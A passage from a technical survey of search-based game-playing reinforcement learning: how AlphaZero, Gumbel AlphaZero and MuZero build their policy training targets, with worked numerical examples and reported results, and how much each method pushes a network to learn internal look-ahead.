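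Frankston and Howard give a small example in which the best first move depends on the second. A single player can go left and receive 1, or go right and then choose between −3 and 2. If the player chooses at random the second time, going right is worth −0.5 on average, so left looks better. With about 1,000 simulations, their search finds that the player should go right twice. It estimates the value of first going right at 1.98, and the training target gives that move a probability of 98.4%. A network that predicts this target has learned the result of a two-step plan, but in such a small game it could simply memorise the answer.

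In a larger game, the pressure to learn look-ahead depends on how well surface features separate the positions where a move works from those where it fails. Suppose that two kinds of position are equally common and look alike to a network without look-ahead. In one kind, the target is (0.17, 0.05, 0.78). In the other, C is no better than A or B, so the target equals the prior of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The network's best prediction for both is the average, about (0.43, 0.12, 0.44). A network that told them apart by looking ahead would have an average loss 0.26 nats lower on these positions. If they made up one in fifty of the training data, the pressure from them would be about 0.005 nats. A heuristic that separated even some of the pairs would reduce it.

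The two kinds of computation can be hard to tell apart, as in the case of ladders in Go. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and every move is forced. The chase ends in capture unless the fleeing stones reach a friendly stone on their path. A network could read the ladder move by move, which can take dozens of plies, or it could check for a suitable stone on the diagonal. Even this check can take many layers in a network of 3×3 convolutions, because each layer passes information only to neighbouring points. A signal needs 18 layers to cross the board, and the 20-block network had 39 in its body.

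Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, although ladders are among the first things human players learn. The delay suggests that neither method was easy to find, but it doesn't show which one the network learned, or whether AlphaGo Zero's understanding of ladders depended partly on the search.

The target also moves as the network learns. If the network in the worked example reaches (0.17, 0.05, 0.78) and the Q-values don't change, the next search of 150 simulations produces a target of about (0.04, 0.01, 0.95). This leaves a KL divergence of 0.12 nats, down from 1.30. Most of the training signal in a position therefore comes from the first correction of a misjudged move. The better priors also guide the search deeper in the tree, so it can find longer lines with the same number of simulations, and later targets can reflect deeper search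 than earlier ones.

### Visit counts from short searches

When the number of simulations is low, the visit counts can be far from the exact solution. Grill and colleagues give three reasons why this makes them poor targets:

- Visit counts respond slowly to new information. Suppose that all three moves in the example have a Q-value of 0.5 for the first 150 simulations, so that C has received 15, and that its Q-value then rises to 0.9. The exact solution puts C at 0.78 straight away. The search would need about 460 more simulations, all through C, to bring its visit share to the same level.
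- Each visit share is a ratio of whole numbers. After five simulations, the share of a move can only be a multiple of 0.2.
- A move that the search never tries cannot gain probability in the target. If untried moves start with a Q-value of 0, as in AlphaGo Zero, the search in the example doesn't try C until it has run about 30 simulations. Up to that point, the target would teach the network that its best move is worthless.

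They tested the exact solution in place of visit counts in a scaled-down version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which uses the same search but learns the rules of its environment. They ran both versions on the Atari game Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, with 5 and with 50 simulations per move, and averaged the scores over eight training runs. At 5 simulations, the version with the exact solution learned much faster and ended with much higher scores. The two versions were close from about 24 simulations, and at 50 the exact solution was only slightly better. They had tuned the settings for the original version, so the comparison did not favour the exact solution.

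The new version used the exact solution as the training target, to choose actions in the game, and to select branches during the search. When Grill and colleagues tested each change separately, the new target brought most of the gain at 5 simulations. At 50 it made no noticeable difference, and the remaining gain came mostly from the change inside the search, where positions deep in the tree still have few visits. This fits the theory, since visit counts and the exact solution are nearly the same target when there are enough simulations for the number of actions. In that case, looking ahead helps a network match either target equally.

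Tasks with more actions need longer searches before this holds. In simulated robot control with effectively 30 actions to choose from, the exact solution again helped most when simulations were few. After training, the two versions scored about the same on three of four such tasks. On the fourth, making a two-legged figure run, the exact solution scored 644 and visit counts scored 533.

Wu describes a related problem in Go. With few simulations, the search usually stays close to the prior, so the policy has little to learn from it. KataGo runs a full search on only a quarter of its turns, plays the rest quickly, and trains only on the fully searched turns. Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant, instead changes the target so that it still improves the policy after very few simulations.

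Frankston and Howard go further and compute the exact solution at every position in the tree. Their search no longer needs visit counts to decide where to look. It allocates simulations in proportion to the prior, so it can evaluate all positions at the same depth in one large batch. With the same number of simulations, it is somewhat weaker than the standard search. In 64 games of Othello with 256 simulations each, it lost by an average of 4 discs. It won by 7.2 discs when it had 512, and still took less than a tenth of the standard search's time. Networks trained with it reached the same quality in about a third of the training time.

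### The raw policy beside the full system

After the 40-day run, Silver and colleagues held a tournament between AlphaGo Zero, its predecessors and its own raw policy, which simply played the most probable move. The other programs had five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero was rated 2,130 points above its raw policy. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144, only 89 points above the raw policy. The raw policy's expected score was therefore about 37% against AlphaGo Fan, which ran a tree search on 176 graphics processors, and about 2% against AlphaGo Lee, the 2016 version that beat Lee Sedol and was rated 3,739.

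These strengths are now out of date. By the time of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's policy network, which also learned from search, was competitive with top professionals even when playing without search.

We can't tell from the size of the gap whether the raw policy looks ahead. The gap can also persist while the network is still learning from the search, because every improvement in the network also strengthens the search it is trained to match.

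Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It matched professional players' moves in 54.3% of test positions, compared with 49.0% for the 20-block network trained by self-play. Yet when both used search, AlphaGo Zero overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. The self-play network had learned something from the search targets that the other network had not learned from human moves. This need not have been look-ahead, because strong human players read out variations before they move, so a network trained on their moves also imitates the results of a search.

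### Trading training for search

If a network can learn what a search finds, more training should reduce the need for search during play. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, using AlphaZero-style networks trained with a 64-node search tree. The training target was adapted from the exact solution of Grill and colleagues, which allowed much smaller trees. Jones then tested networks for the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

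A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. This held even for a tree with a single node, which contains only the current position, so the network plays without search. At this rate, going from 64 nodes to one requires about 34 times as much training computation, and going from 512 to one requires about 200 times as much.

Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less computation during a game than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all positions. In these experiments, the added training computation went into larger networks as well as longer runs, so some of the gain comes from the network's greater capacity to store patterns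 or calculate internally. The trade-off shows that a network can replace the search's contribution to playing strength on a small board, but not that it performs the same steps.

Strength also grew smoothly with computation. In the middle of the range, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, another board game. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump at some point, which might have indicated that a network had reached a key insight, but found no jump. A network suddenly acquiring a general method of looking ahead might have caused such a jump. However, a smooth curve is compatible with gradual or partial look-ahead, or with a sudden change that affected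 only a small share of positions.

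## Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero: targets built from action values

Visit counts make a poor target after a short search, because any move the search never tries gets a target probability of zero. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, redesigned AlphaZero's search so that it could improve the policy after as few as two simulations. They changed how the search picks moves at the root and how it divides its simulations among them, and they built the training target from Q-values instead of visit counts. The resulting algorithm is called Gumbel AlphaZero, and Gumbel MuZero makes the same changes to MuZero, which searches inside a learned model of the game.

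### How a short search can make play worse

Danihelka and colleagues give a small counterexample. A position has three moves, A, B and C, with true Q-values of 0, 0 and 1. The policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player who samples a move from this policy has an expected return of 0.2. Suppose instead that the player can run only two simulations, uses them to search the two most likely moves, and plays the better one. Those moves are A and B, so the player never picks C, and the expected return drops to 0.

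AlphaZero's random noise at the root sometimes brings a move like C into the search. But if the network's policy is already the best possible, the noise can only make it worse. Neither method guarantees a policy improvement, which requires the chosen move's expected value to be at least Σ π(a) q(a), where π is the network's policy and q(a) is the true Q-value of move a.

### Sampling moves with Gumbel noise

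The new search uses the Gumbel-Top-k trick to draw the moves it will examine at random from the policy, without drawing any move twice. The network computes a score, or logit, for each move, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. To each move's logit, the search adds a random number g(a) drawn from the Gumbel distribution. (One way to get such a number is −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.) The move with the highest total is a random draw from the policy. The k moves with the highest totals are a random sample, as if the search had drawn them one at a time and removed each from the pool.

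In the counterexample, a sample of two moves includes C with probability 0.486. C comes first with probability 0.2, second after A with probability 0.2, and second after B with probability 0.086.

After evaluating the sampled moves, the search chooses the one with the highest

g(a) + logits(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is any increasing function and sets how much the Q-values count against the prior. The numbers g(a) are the same ones that selected the sample. With fresh noise, the prior would count twice, once when a move enters the sample and again in the final choice.

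Suppose σ(q) = 5q and g is −0.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.3 for C. Using the logarithms of the probabilities as logits and adding g gives totals of −0.89, −0.10 and −0.31. The search therefore tries B and C, whose values turn out to be 0 and 1. Adding σ(q) raises C's total to 4.69 and leaves B's at −0.10, so the search chooses C. Over all possible draws of g, it chooses C about 48% of the time, which raises the expected return from 0.2 to 0.48.

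This procedure provably never lowers the expected return. For any fixed draw of the random numbers, let x be the sampled move with the highest total before the search and y the sampled move with the highest total after it. The total for x is at least the total for y before the σ(q) terms are added, and the total for y is at least the total for x afterwards, so σ(q(y)) must be at least σ(q(x)). Because σ is increasing, q(y) is at least q(x). This holds for every draw of the random numbers, so the average Q-value of y is at least that of x, which is a move drawn from the raw policy.

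The proof requires correct Q-values, but in practice they depend on the value network. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* points out that a policy that improves according to approximate values may not improve the true return. If the value network overrates the position after A, the search will favour A, and training will pass the mistake on to the policy.

### Sequential Halving

When there are more simulations than sampled moves, the search has to choose which moves to revisit. PUCT comes from research on slot machines ("bandits"), where the goal is to minimise cumulative regret, the total loss over all pulls. But simulations at the root are not real moves and use only time. *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) explains that only the final choice matters there, which favours an algorithm that minimises simple regret, the loss from that one choice. Deeper in the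 tree, there is also a case for keeping cumulative regret low, because this concentrates the search on promising lines.

Sequential Halving is an algorithm for minimizing simple regret. It divides the simulations equally among several rounds. In each round, it splits them equally among the remaining moves and then drops the worse half of those moves. The total number of simulations must be known in advance, and *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) notes that it often is.

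*Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applied Gumbel AlphaZero to chemical engineering and gives a typical schedule. The search samples 16 actions and runs four rounds with 16, 8, 4 and 2 of them, giving each remaining action 3, 6, 12 and 28 simulations respectively, for a total of 200. The last two actions receive 49 simulations each over the whole search, while eight actions are dropped after 3.

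The basic version of the Gumbel search keeps the old selection rule below the root. A "full" version instead chooses actions there so that their visits stay in proportion to an improved policy at that position, but Danihelka and colleagues found only a small benefit from this on 9×9 Go.

### Completed Q-values

The simplest target for the network is the move that the search chose, with the loss −log π(chosen move). Danihelka and colleagues consider this good enough for many applications. Their main method uses more of what the search found. It gives every move a completed Q-value:

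- A move that the search visited keeps the Q-value from the search.
- A move that the search did not visit gets v, the expected return of the policy itself, Σ π(a) q(a).

The target is then

π′ = softmax(logits + σ(completed Q))

A visited move gains weight if it is better than the policy's average and loses weight if it is worse. Unvisited moves keep their weight. The softmax then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so unvisited moves can gain probability when the visited moves turn out badly.

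In the counterexample, v is 0.2. With σ(q) = 5q, the target depends on which two moves the search happens to try:

| Moves searched | Chance | Target for A | Target for B | Target for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| A and C | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| B and C | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Even when the search tries only the two bad moves, the target doubles C's probability. Averaged over many searches, it gives C 0.67.

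This target also has a proof of improvement. Let w(a) be the factor exp(σ(completed Q(a)) − σ(v)) by which the target multiplies a move's weight, and Z the sum of the new weights. The change in expected return is then

(1/Z) · Σ π(a) · (w(a) − 1) · (q(a) − v)

No term in this sum can be negative, because the two brackets have the same sign or are both zero for a visited move, and the first bracket is zero for an unvisited move. As before, the proof requires correct Q-values for the visited moves, but it also requires the correct v.

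In practice, v has to be estimated. Using the value network's estimate directly would work, but Danihelka and colleagues got better results on 9×9 Go by mixing it with the Q-values from the search:

v_mix = (v̂ + N · q̄) / (1 + N)

Here v̂ is the value network's estimate, N is the number of simulations, and q̄ is the average Q-value of the visited moves, weighted by their priors. If v̂ is 0.2 and the search has tried only A and B, then v_mix is 0.067 and the target for the untried move C is 0.26 instead of 0.40.

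The function σ multiplies the Q-value by (50 + the visit count of the most visited move) and by a constant, which was 1 for board games and 0.1 for Atari. With two simulations in Go, the multiplier is 51, far above the 5 in the examples. A Q-value difference of 0.1 then changes the odds between two moves by a factor of about 160. As with AlphaZero's target, the prior matters less as the search gets longer.

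The Gumbel target solves nearly the same optimisation problem that Grill and colleagues found behind AlphaZero's visit counts, but with the two policies in the KL penalty swapped. In the earlier example with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and Q-values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, visit counts from 150 simulations approximate (0.17, 0.05, 0.78). With a penalty of the same size, σ(q) = 10q and the Gumbel formula gives (0.11, 0.03, 0.86). When the search is long enough to visit every reasonable move, the two targets train the network towards similar policies.

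### Learning from two simulations

Danihelka and colleagues trained networks on 9×9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 and 200 simulations per move. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. When self-play was the bottleneck, training with 16 simulations was about 11 times as fast as training with 200.

Results were similar on the Atari game Ms Pacman, where MuZero failed with 4 or fewer simulations and Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. Atari games have at most 18 actions, and with 18 or fewer simulations the search tried each sampled action once, so Sequential Halving had no effect. The gains therefore came from the sampling and the new target.

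With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on full-size Go. In chess, Gumbel AlphaZero performed as well as AlphaZero. The changes were meant to improve short searches without making long ones worse.

All the networks in the main 9×9 Go comparison used 800 simulations per move in the rating games, even those trained with two. The Elo ratings therefore measure the policy and value networks together with a long search, not the raw policy alone. An appendix also rates the Gumbel MuZero networks with shorter searches, down to the raw policy alone, to show how much the number of simulations matters during play.

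*MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compared the original and Gumbel algorithms on 9×9 Go, Othello and 57 Atari games. (This Wu did not write the KataGo paper.) Each board-game network had three residual blocks and trained on 600,000 games. AlphaZero and MuZero used 200 simulations per move, and the Gumbel versions used 2 or 16.

On Go, the networks trained with 200 simulations were the strongest. Gumbel AlphaZero learned slowly with 2 simulations but ended up about as strong as with 16. Gumbel MuZero with 2 simulations was the weakest of the six networks, perhaps because 2 simulations were too few to learn a model of the game. On Othello, training with 2 simulations worked as well as training with 16, or slightly better. These ratings also came from games played with search, this time with 400 simulations per move.

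When the algorithms get equal training time instead of equal numbers of games, however, Gumbel AlphaZero with 2 simulations reaches about the same strength on Othello as AlphaZero with 200. It could run 4,860 rounds of training in the time AlphaZero needed for 300. Many targets from shallow searches could therefore replace fewer targets from deep ones, at least for a program that also searches when it plays.

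MuZero with 50 simulations had the best score, or tied for it, in 40 of the 57 Atari games. In Centipede it scored 49,823, compared with 30,750 for Gumbel MuZero with 18 simulations and 9,947 with 2. Wu and colleagues suspect that such games need precise sequences of actions. In the shooting game Phoenix, however, Gumbel MuZero with 2 simulations scored more than MuZero with 50. MuZero learned to hide at the edge of the screen, where it survived longer but could not beat the boss, while Gumbel MuZero moved into the line of fire and died sooner.

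They also tried increasing the number of simulations per search from 2 to 200 during training, while keeping the total the same as with a constant 16. The resulting networks were weaker than those trained with a constant 16 for most of the run but stronger at the end. On Othello, Gumbel AlphaZero gained 276 Elo in the last sixth of training, about when the searches became longer than 16 simulations. They attribute this to long searches being wasted while the network's evaluations are still inaccurate. The method did not help on Atari overall.

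### How short searches change the pressure

With two simulations, the search tries two different moves and evaluates the position after each, so the target combines one ply of external look-ahead with the value network's estimate of what follows. In the settings of Danihelka and colleagues, the search is still only one ply deep with 16 simulations, because each tries a different move. With 32, the most visited moves get four simulations each, so no line can be longer than four plies. With 200, the most visited moves get about 50 each, enough to follow some lines a long way.

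In the chess puzzle with the knight sacrifice, a long search can play out the capture and the rook mate, and the target will then favour the knight move even if the value network misjudges the position. A search with two simulations reaches no further than the position after the sacrifice, where White is a knight down. If the value network rates that position as bad, the target lowers the knight move's probability, and a policy network that had computed the mate internally would have a higher loss than one that hadn't. Until the value network improves, training on this position therefore discourages looking ahead.

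Over many iterations, one-ply searches can still produce targets that reflect events many plies away, because the value network learns from the results of games. If White sometimes plays the sacrifice and then finds the mate, the value network learns that such positions are winning. Later searches then give the knight move a high Q-value, and the policy network learns to prefer it. But this foresight has to come through the value network, which also has only one forward pass in which to look ahead or recognise a pattern.

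Sampling further weakens the pressure to look ahead, as a variant of the counterexample shows. Take two equally common kinds of position that look alike without look-ahead. In one kind, move C has a Q-value of 1 and the other two moves have 0. In the other kind, all three have 0. The value network can't tell the two kinds apart, so it estimates 0.1 for both. If the search tried all three moves, with σ(q) = 5q, distinguishing the two kinds by looking ahead would lower a network's average loss by 0.37 nats. If the search samples two moves and uses the value network's estimate for the unsampled move, the advantage falls to 0.08 nats. In half of the searches, C isn't sampled, so the target is the same for both kinds.

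This calculation assumes that the value network's output reflects how good C is one ply later. If it doesn't, the Q-values are the same in both kinds of position and the pressure is zero. So we should expect short searches to reward looking about one ply ahead, and to reward looking further ahead only to the extent that the value network has already learned to recognise the results.

### Similar targets without a search

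Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, removed the search from training altogether. Their method, KLENT, has a network head that predicts the Q-value of every move directly from the current position. The target for the policy is

π′(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + β log π(a)) / (α + β) )

If α is zero, this has the same form as the Gumbel target. A positive α keeps the policy more random, which helps exploration. The network learns its Q-values from a mixture of game results and its own later estimates.

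They showed how such values spread in a game where two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a total, and whoever reaches 7 wins. The network learned the values near the end of the game before those near the start. In this game, the results of deep look-ahead reduce to a simple rule, leaving the total at 1 or 4, that a player can apply without looking ahead.

Ota and colleagues also compared raw policies, which is rare in this literature. They trained KLENT, Gumbel AlphaZero with 32 simulations per move and several other methods on five board games, then tested each raw policy, without search, against a fixed opponent. Gumbel AlphaZero needed 300 million simulator evaluations to reach an average win rate of 50%, while KLENT needed 75 million. The two were about equally efficient in Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess, which have small boards and few legal moves, but KLENT was well ahead in 9×9 Go,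 Hex and Othello. When both were given an 800-simulation search after 800 million evaluations, KLENT won 77% of its games against a common opponent and Gumbel AlphaZero won 54%.

The two methods differed in their value targets and amount of play as well as their policy targets. Gumbel AlphaZero uses most of its evaluations inside the search, so KLENT plays roughly thirty times as many moves with the same number of evaluations. Ota and colleagues add that their results concern efficiency and don't rule out an advantage for search when computation is plentiful. Even so, a network can learn a strong raw policy from targets that contain no external look-ahead.

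### Refinements from 2026

The Gumbel target trusts all the visited moves at a position equally. A move that dropped out after 3 simulations has its Q-value multiplied by the same number as a finalist with 49, although its estimate is probably much less reliable. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, replaced the common multiplier with a separate one for each move:

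π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp( A(a) / η(a) ), where η(a) = β · (τ² + s²(a)) / τ²

A(a) is the move's advantage, its Q-value minus the policy's average, and s²(a) is the uncertainty of that advantage. The constants β and τ² control how much the policy changes and how strongly uncertainty limits the change. In the search, the variance of a Q-value is assumed to be proportional to 1/N(a), so moves with few visits change the policy less.

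On 9×9 Go, the new formula raised Gumbel AlphaZero's rating by 108 Elo, averaged over five training runs. The lead grew to 277 Elo when the network also had a head that predicted a Q-value for each move, although the same head made the original Gumbel AlphaZero weaker. Completed Q-values give every unsearched move the same value, which discards any differences between the moves but also averages out errors. Predicting a separate value for each move brings back both, so the predictions are useful only if the formula allows for their uncertainty.

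For visited moves, the Q-value head trains on the values from the search. For some unvisited moves, it trains on the value network's estimate of the position after the move. The network therefore has to predict, in one forward pass, how it would judge positions one ply later. This rewards one-ply foresight more directly than a policy target does, though the network could still make these predictions through pattern recognition. Oren and colleagues measured playing strength with search and did not examine the network's internal computation.

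*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) extends the method to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at each joint. The usual policy network outputs a Gaussian (a bell curve) for each quantity. Training on the search's chosen action shifts the curve towards that action, but also widens the curve if the action is more than one standard deviation from the centre. The best of several samples often is, so the policy stays too random. The new method divides the range of each quantity into 31 bins and learns a probability for each bin, so the network can match the search's choice to within the width of a bin.

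For every decision, the search compares 8 candidate actions using 16 simulations, shifts the policy towards the winner, and repeats the process once with new candidates. On a task where a simulated dog has to run, the method scored 613, compared with 406 for the same base system with a Gaussian policy. That difference also includes the effect of the second round. When both versions had the same number of candidates, simulations and rounds, the version with bins still scored about 140 to 150 points higher on three humanoid tasks. On a harder set of humanoid tasks, a second round of search raised the average normalised score by 0.056, but four rounds did no better than two. Performance fell steadily with fewer candidates and simulations, although the network could still learn with 2 candidates and 4 simulations.

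## MuZero: search inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules with a neural network that learns to predict what follows from each move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari games and outscored the previous best program in 42 of them.

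Part of MuZero's network therefore learns to model the effects of actions. This could lead the rest of the network to look ahead too, or it could make looking ahead less useful in that part.

### Three functions and a search

MuZero learns three functions together:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns the observations up to the present time t into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
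- The dynamics function, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k), takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k), returns action probabilities and a value for any hidden state.

The superscript k counts steps inside the model. In board games, h and g each have 16 residual blocks, and f adds only a few layers. Training does not require a hidden state to look like a board.

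The raw policy is f(h(o)), which never uses g, so any internal look-ahead must happen in h and the policy head. The search still counts as external because hand-written code stores the tree and decides which actions to pass to g.

The search works much like AlphaZero's, but each node of the tree holds a hidden state instead of a position. The search computes s⁰ once, for the root. Each simulation follows a version of the PUCT rule down the tree, calls g once to create a new hidden state, and calls f once to get that state's priors and value. Backup also adds up any rewards predicted along the path. Because Atari scores have no fixed range, MuZero rescales the Q-values to lie between 0 and 1 before it compares them.

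MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search can try them, though the network soon learns to give them low probabilities because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

When there are too many actions to list, a variant called Sampled MuZero searches only a random sample of them. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) applies it to simulated robot control and Go. The policy's training target covers only the sampled actions, with weights that correct for how likely each was to be sampled, and it approaches the full target as the sample grows.

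### The unrolled loss

A training example starts from a real position at time t and includes the K actions that followed it in the recorded game. The network applies h once and then g K times, using the recorded actions. The loss is

l_t = Σ [ l_r(u_(t+k), r^k) + l_v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l_p(π_(t+k), p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K. Here u is the actual reward, z is the value target, and π_(t+k) is the search target from the real position k steps later. The policy loss l_p is the usual cross-entropy. (Gumbel MuZero builds π from Q-values, but trains the three functions in the same way.) Schrittwieser and colleagues always used K = 5. In board games they left out the reward term and used the final result as the value target.

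The prediction p² therefore has to match the result of a search run two moves later, although the network receives only the present observations and the two moves, not the later board.

Take the chess puzzle with the knight sacrifice, and suppose that the recorded game followed the winning line. With K = 2 and some invented probabilities, the training example looks like this:

| k | Hidden state | Move to predict | Network's probability | Search target | Gradient factor |
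|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s⁰ = h(board) | knight to g6 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/2 |
| 1 | s¹ = g(s⁰, knight to g6) | pawn takes knight | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1/4 |
| 2 | s² = g(s¹, pawn takes knight) | rook to h4, mate | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1/8 |

The gradient factors follow from two adjustments that the paper describes. MuZero divides the loss of each head by K, and it halves the gradient each time it passes back through g. The policy losses then send the following gradient to s⁰:

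½ · F₀ᵀe₀ + ¼ · G₁ᵀF₁ᵀe₁ + ⅛ · G₁ᵀG₂ᵀF₂ᵀe₂

Here e_k = p^k − π_(t+k) is the error in the move probabilities. The matrix F_k contains the derivatives of the policy head's scores with respect to s^k, and G_k contains the derivatives of s^k with respect to s^(k−1).

All three terms propagate back into h. The last one comes from the rook move, which the network rated at 0.20 instead of 0.95. It adjusts f to recognise the mate in s², g to preserve the relevant information at both steps, and h to put that information into s⁰. The value losses, which train the network to predict White's win at each step, propagate back the same way.

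### Effects on the representation and the policy head

The representation function h doesn't receive the future actions, and the same position can occur in games that continue differently, so s⁰ must support good predictions for any action sequence that g might receive. Training therefore pushes h to preserve and organise the information that later policies, values and rewards depend on. In the puzzle, this includes whether a rook can reach h4 and where the king could go. Once s⁰ contains these features, the policy head can also use them to choose the present move, which might make internal look-ahead easier to learn.

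But s⁰ doesn't have to contain the rook move itself. A full description of the present board would be enough if g learned the rules and f learned to recognise a mate in one. Each use of g adds 16 residual blocks, so p² is computed by at least 48 blocks, compared with 16 for the raw policy. By then g has also received the first two moves of the line, so only the last one is left to find. The network can therefore lower its later losses without h working out any future moves.

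KataGo's extra output has to predict the opponent's reply without receiving the player's move. If the player chooses equally often between two moves with different best replies, the output's cross-entropy can't fall below 0.69 nats. MuZero's network receives the move, so it can reduce the loss to zero. Training on later steps teaches the network to judge positions after given moves, but not to find those moves from the present position.

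The policy loss at k = 0 has the same form as AlphaZero's, and the dynamics function can't help reduce it. We should therefore expect this loss to put about as much pressure on h and the policy head as AlphaZero's loss puts on a network of the same size. The later losses might make look-ahead easier by supplying useful features, or harder by using up capacity in h.

Some indirect evidence suggests that h does computation that later steps can use. MuZero slightly outplayed AlphaZero in Go, although it used 16 blocks for each new position and AlphaZero used 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may store its computation in the search tree and analyse the position further each time it applies g. They also found that a fully trained MuZero played Atari games well with the raw policy alone, which they took as a sign that the policy had internalised the benefits of search. However,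 search added little on Atari, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations. In Go, longer searches made a much larger difference throughout training.

### Value equivalence

MuZero's model only needs to predict rewards, values and policies correctly, so it can leave out everything else about the environment. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) formalizes this idea using Bellman updates, which replace each state's value with the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if the Bellman update for every policy and value function in those sets gives the same result in both models.

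*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser condition, which requires every policy in a chosen set to have the same value in the model as in the real environment. If the set includes all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. Without further information, leaving out even one policy breaks this guarantee, because that policy could be the only optimal one. The model can still be quite unlike the environment. In a grid of four connected rooms, one such model allowed diagonal steps that the environment forbids, but the errors cancelled and every policy had the correct value.

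They also analysed a simplified MuZero loss without the policy term, and proved under a smoothness assumption that

C · E[loss] ≥ ‖v_π − T^K v_π‖²

where v_π is the true value of the behaviour policy π (the one that plays the training games), T^K stands for K Bellman updates in the model, and C is a constant. A low loss therefore guarantees accurate values for the behaviour policy, but for no other. When Grimm and colleagues added a loss for the values of past policies, MuZero's median score on Atari improved slightly.

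The guarantee also depends on whether the model is deterministic. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the model draws its next state at random, losses like MuZero's also penalise variation in the predicted values, and can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function is deterministic.

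Value equivalence makes internal look-ahead harder to detect. A network could represent a future position by little more than its value and its best moves. A researcher who searched the activations for the future locations of pieces might then find nothing, even if the network was looking ahead.

### Reanalyse

Search targets go out of date. Suppose a search early in training missed the mate and gave the knight sacrifice 5% of its simulations. While that target stays in the training data, it trains the network to avoid the winning move, even if a new search would give the move 90%. Reanalyse solves this by rerunning the search on stored positions with the latest network. In the 2019 version, fresh searches supplied the policy target for 80% of updates. With 200 million frames of each Atari game, MuZero's median score reached 731% of the human level, compared with 431% for the best earlier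 program.

*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy target can be up to date even if the game is old, because it depends only on the stored position and the current network. The value target, however, includes rewards from the recorded game, which an older policy played.

Fresh targets keep the policy network learning from a search that is better than its current policy. Reanalyse can also keep training the network on old games with tactical traps that no longer appear in new ones, and use better targets than before. This could increase the pressure on the network to look ahead, if the learned model handles these positions correctly.

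MuZero can even learn entirely from stored games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this using recorded play in 46 Atari games from DQN, an older learning program. They compared networks that learned to copy the recorded actions with one that learned from Reanalyse's search targets, and tried three ways of choosing actions. In the median scores below, 0 is random play and 100 is DQN's level.

| Policy target | Unrolled steps | Raw policy | Highest-value action | MCTS |
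|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | 0 | 60.6 | 92.2 | – |
| Recorded action | 1 | 61.4 | 105.0 | 137.3 |
| Recorded action | 5 | 54.0 | 159.2 | 169.7 |
| Search target | 5 | 203.2 | 239.9 | 265.3 |

Unrolling the model for more steps made the value predictions much more useful but did not improve the raw policy. Training on search targets more than tripled the raw policy's score. Better features in s⁰ are evidently not enough if the policy head is trained on a poor target. But a network that copies mediocre play will play at about that level however good its features are, so the table doesn't show whether unrolling helps a policy network match a search.

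### How accurate is the learned model?

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's model predicts rewards and how much planning with it can improve a policy. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a moving cart must balance a pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They measured the gap between the total reward a sequence of actions earns and the total the model predicts.

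For the agent's own behaviour policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The model had been trained on unrolls of these same lengths, so it was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered its data.

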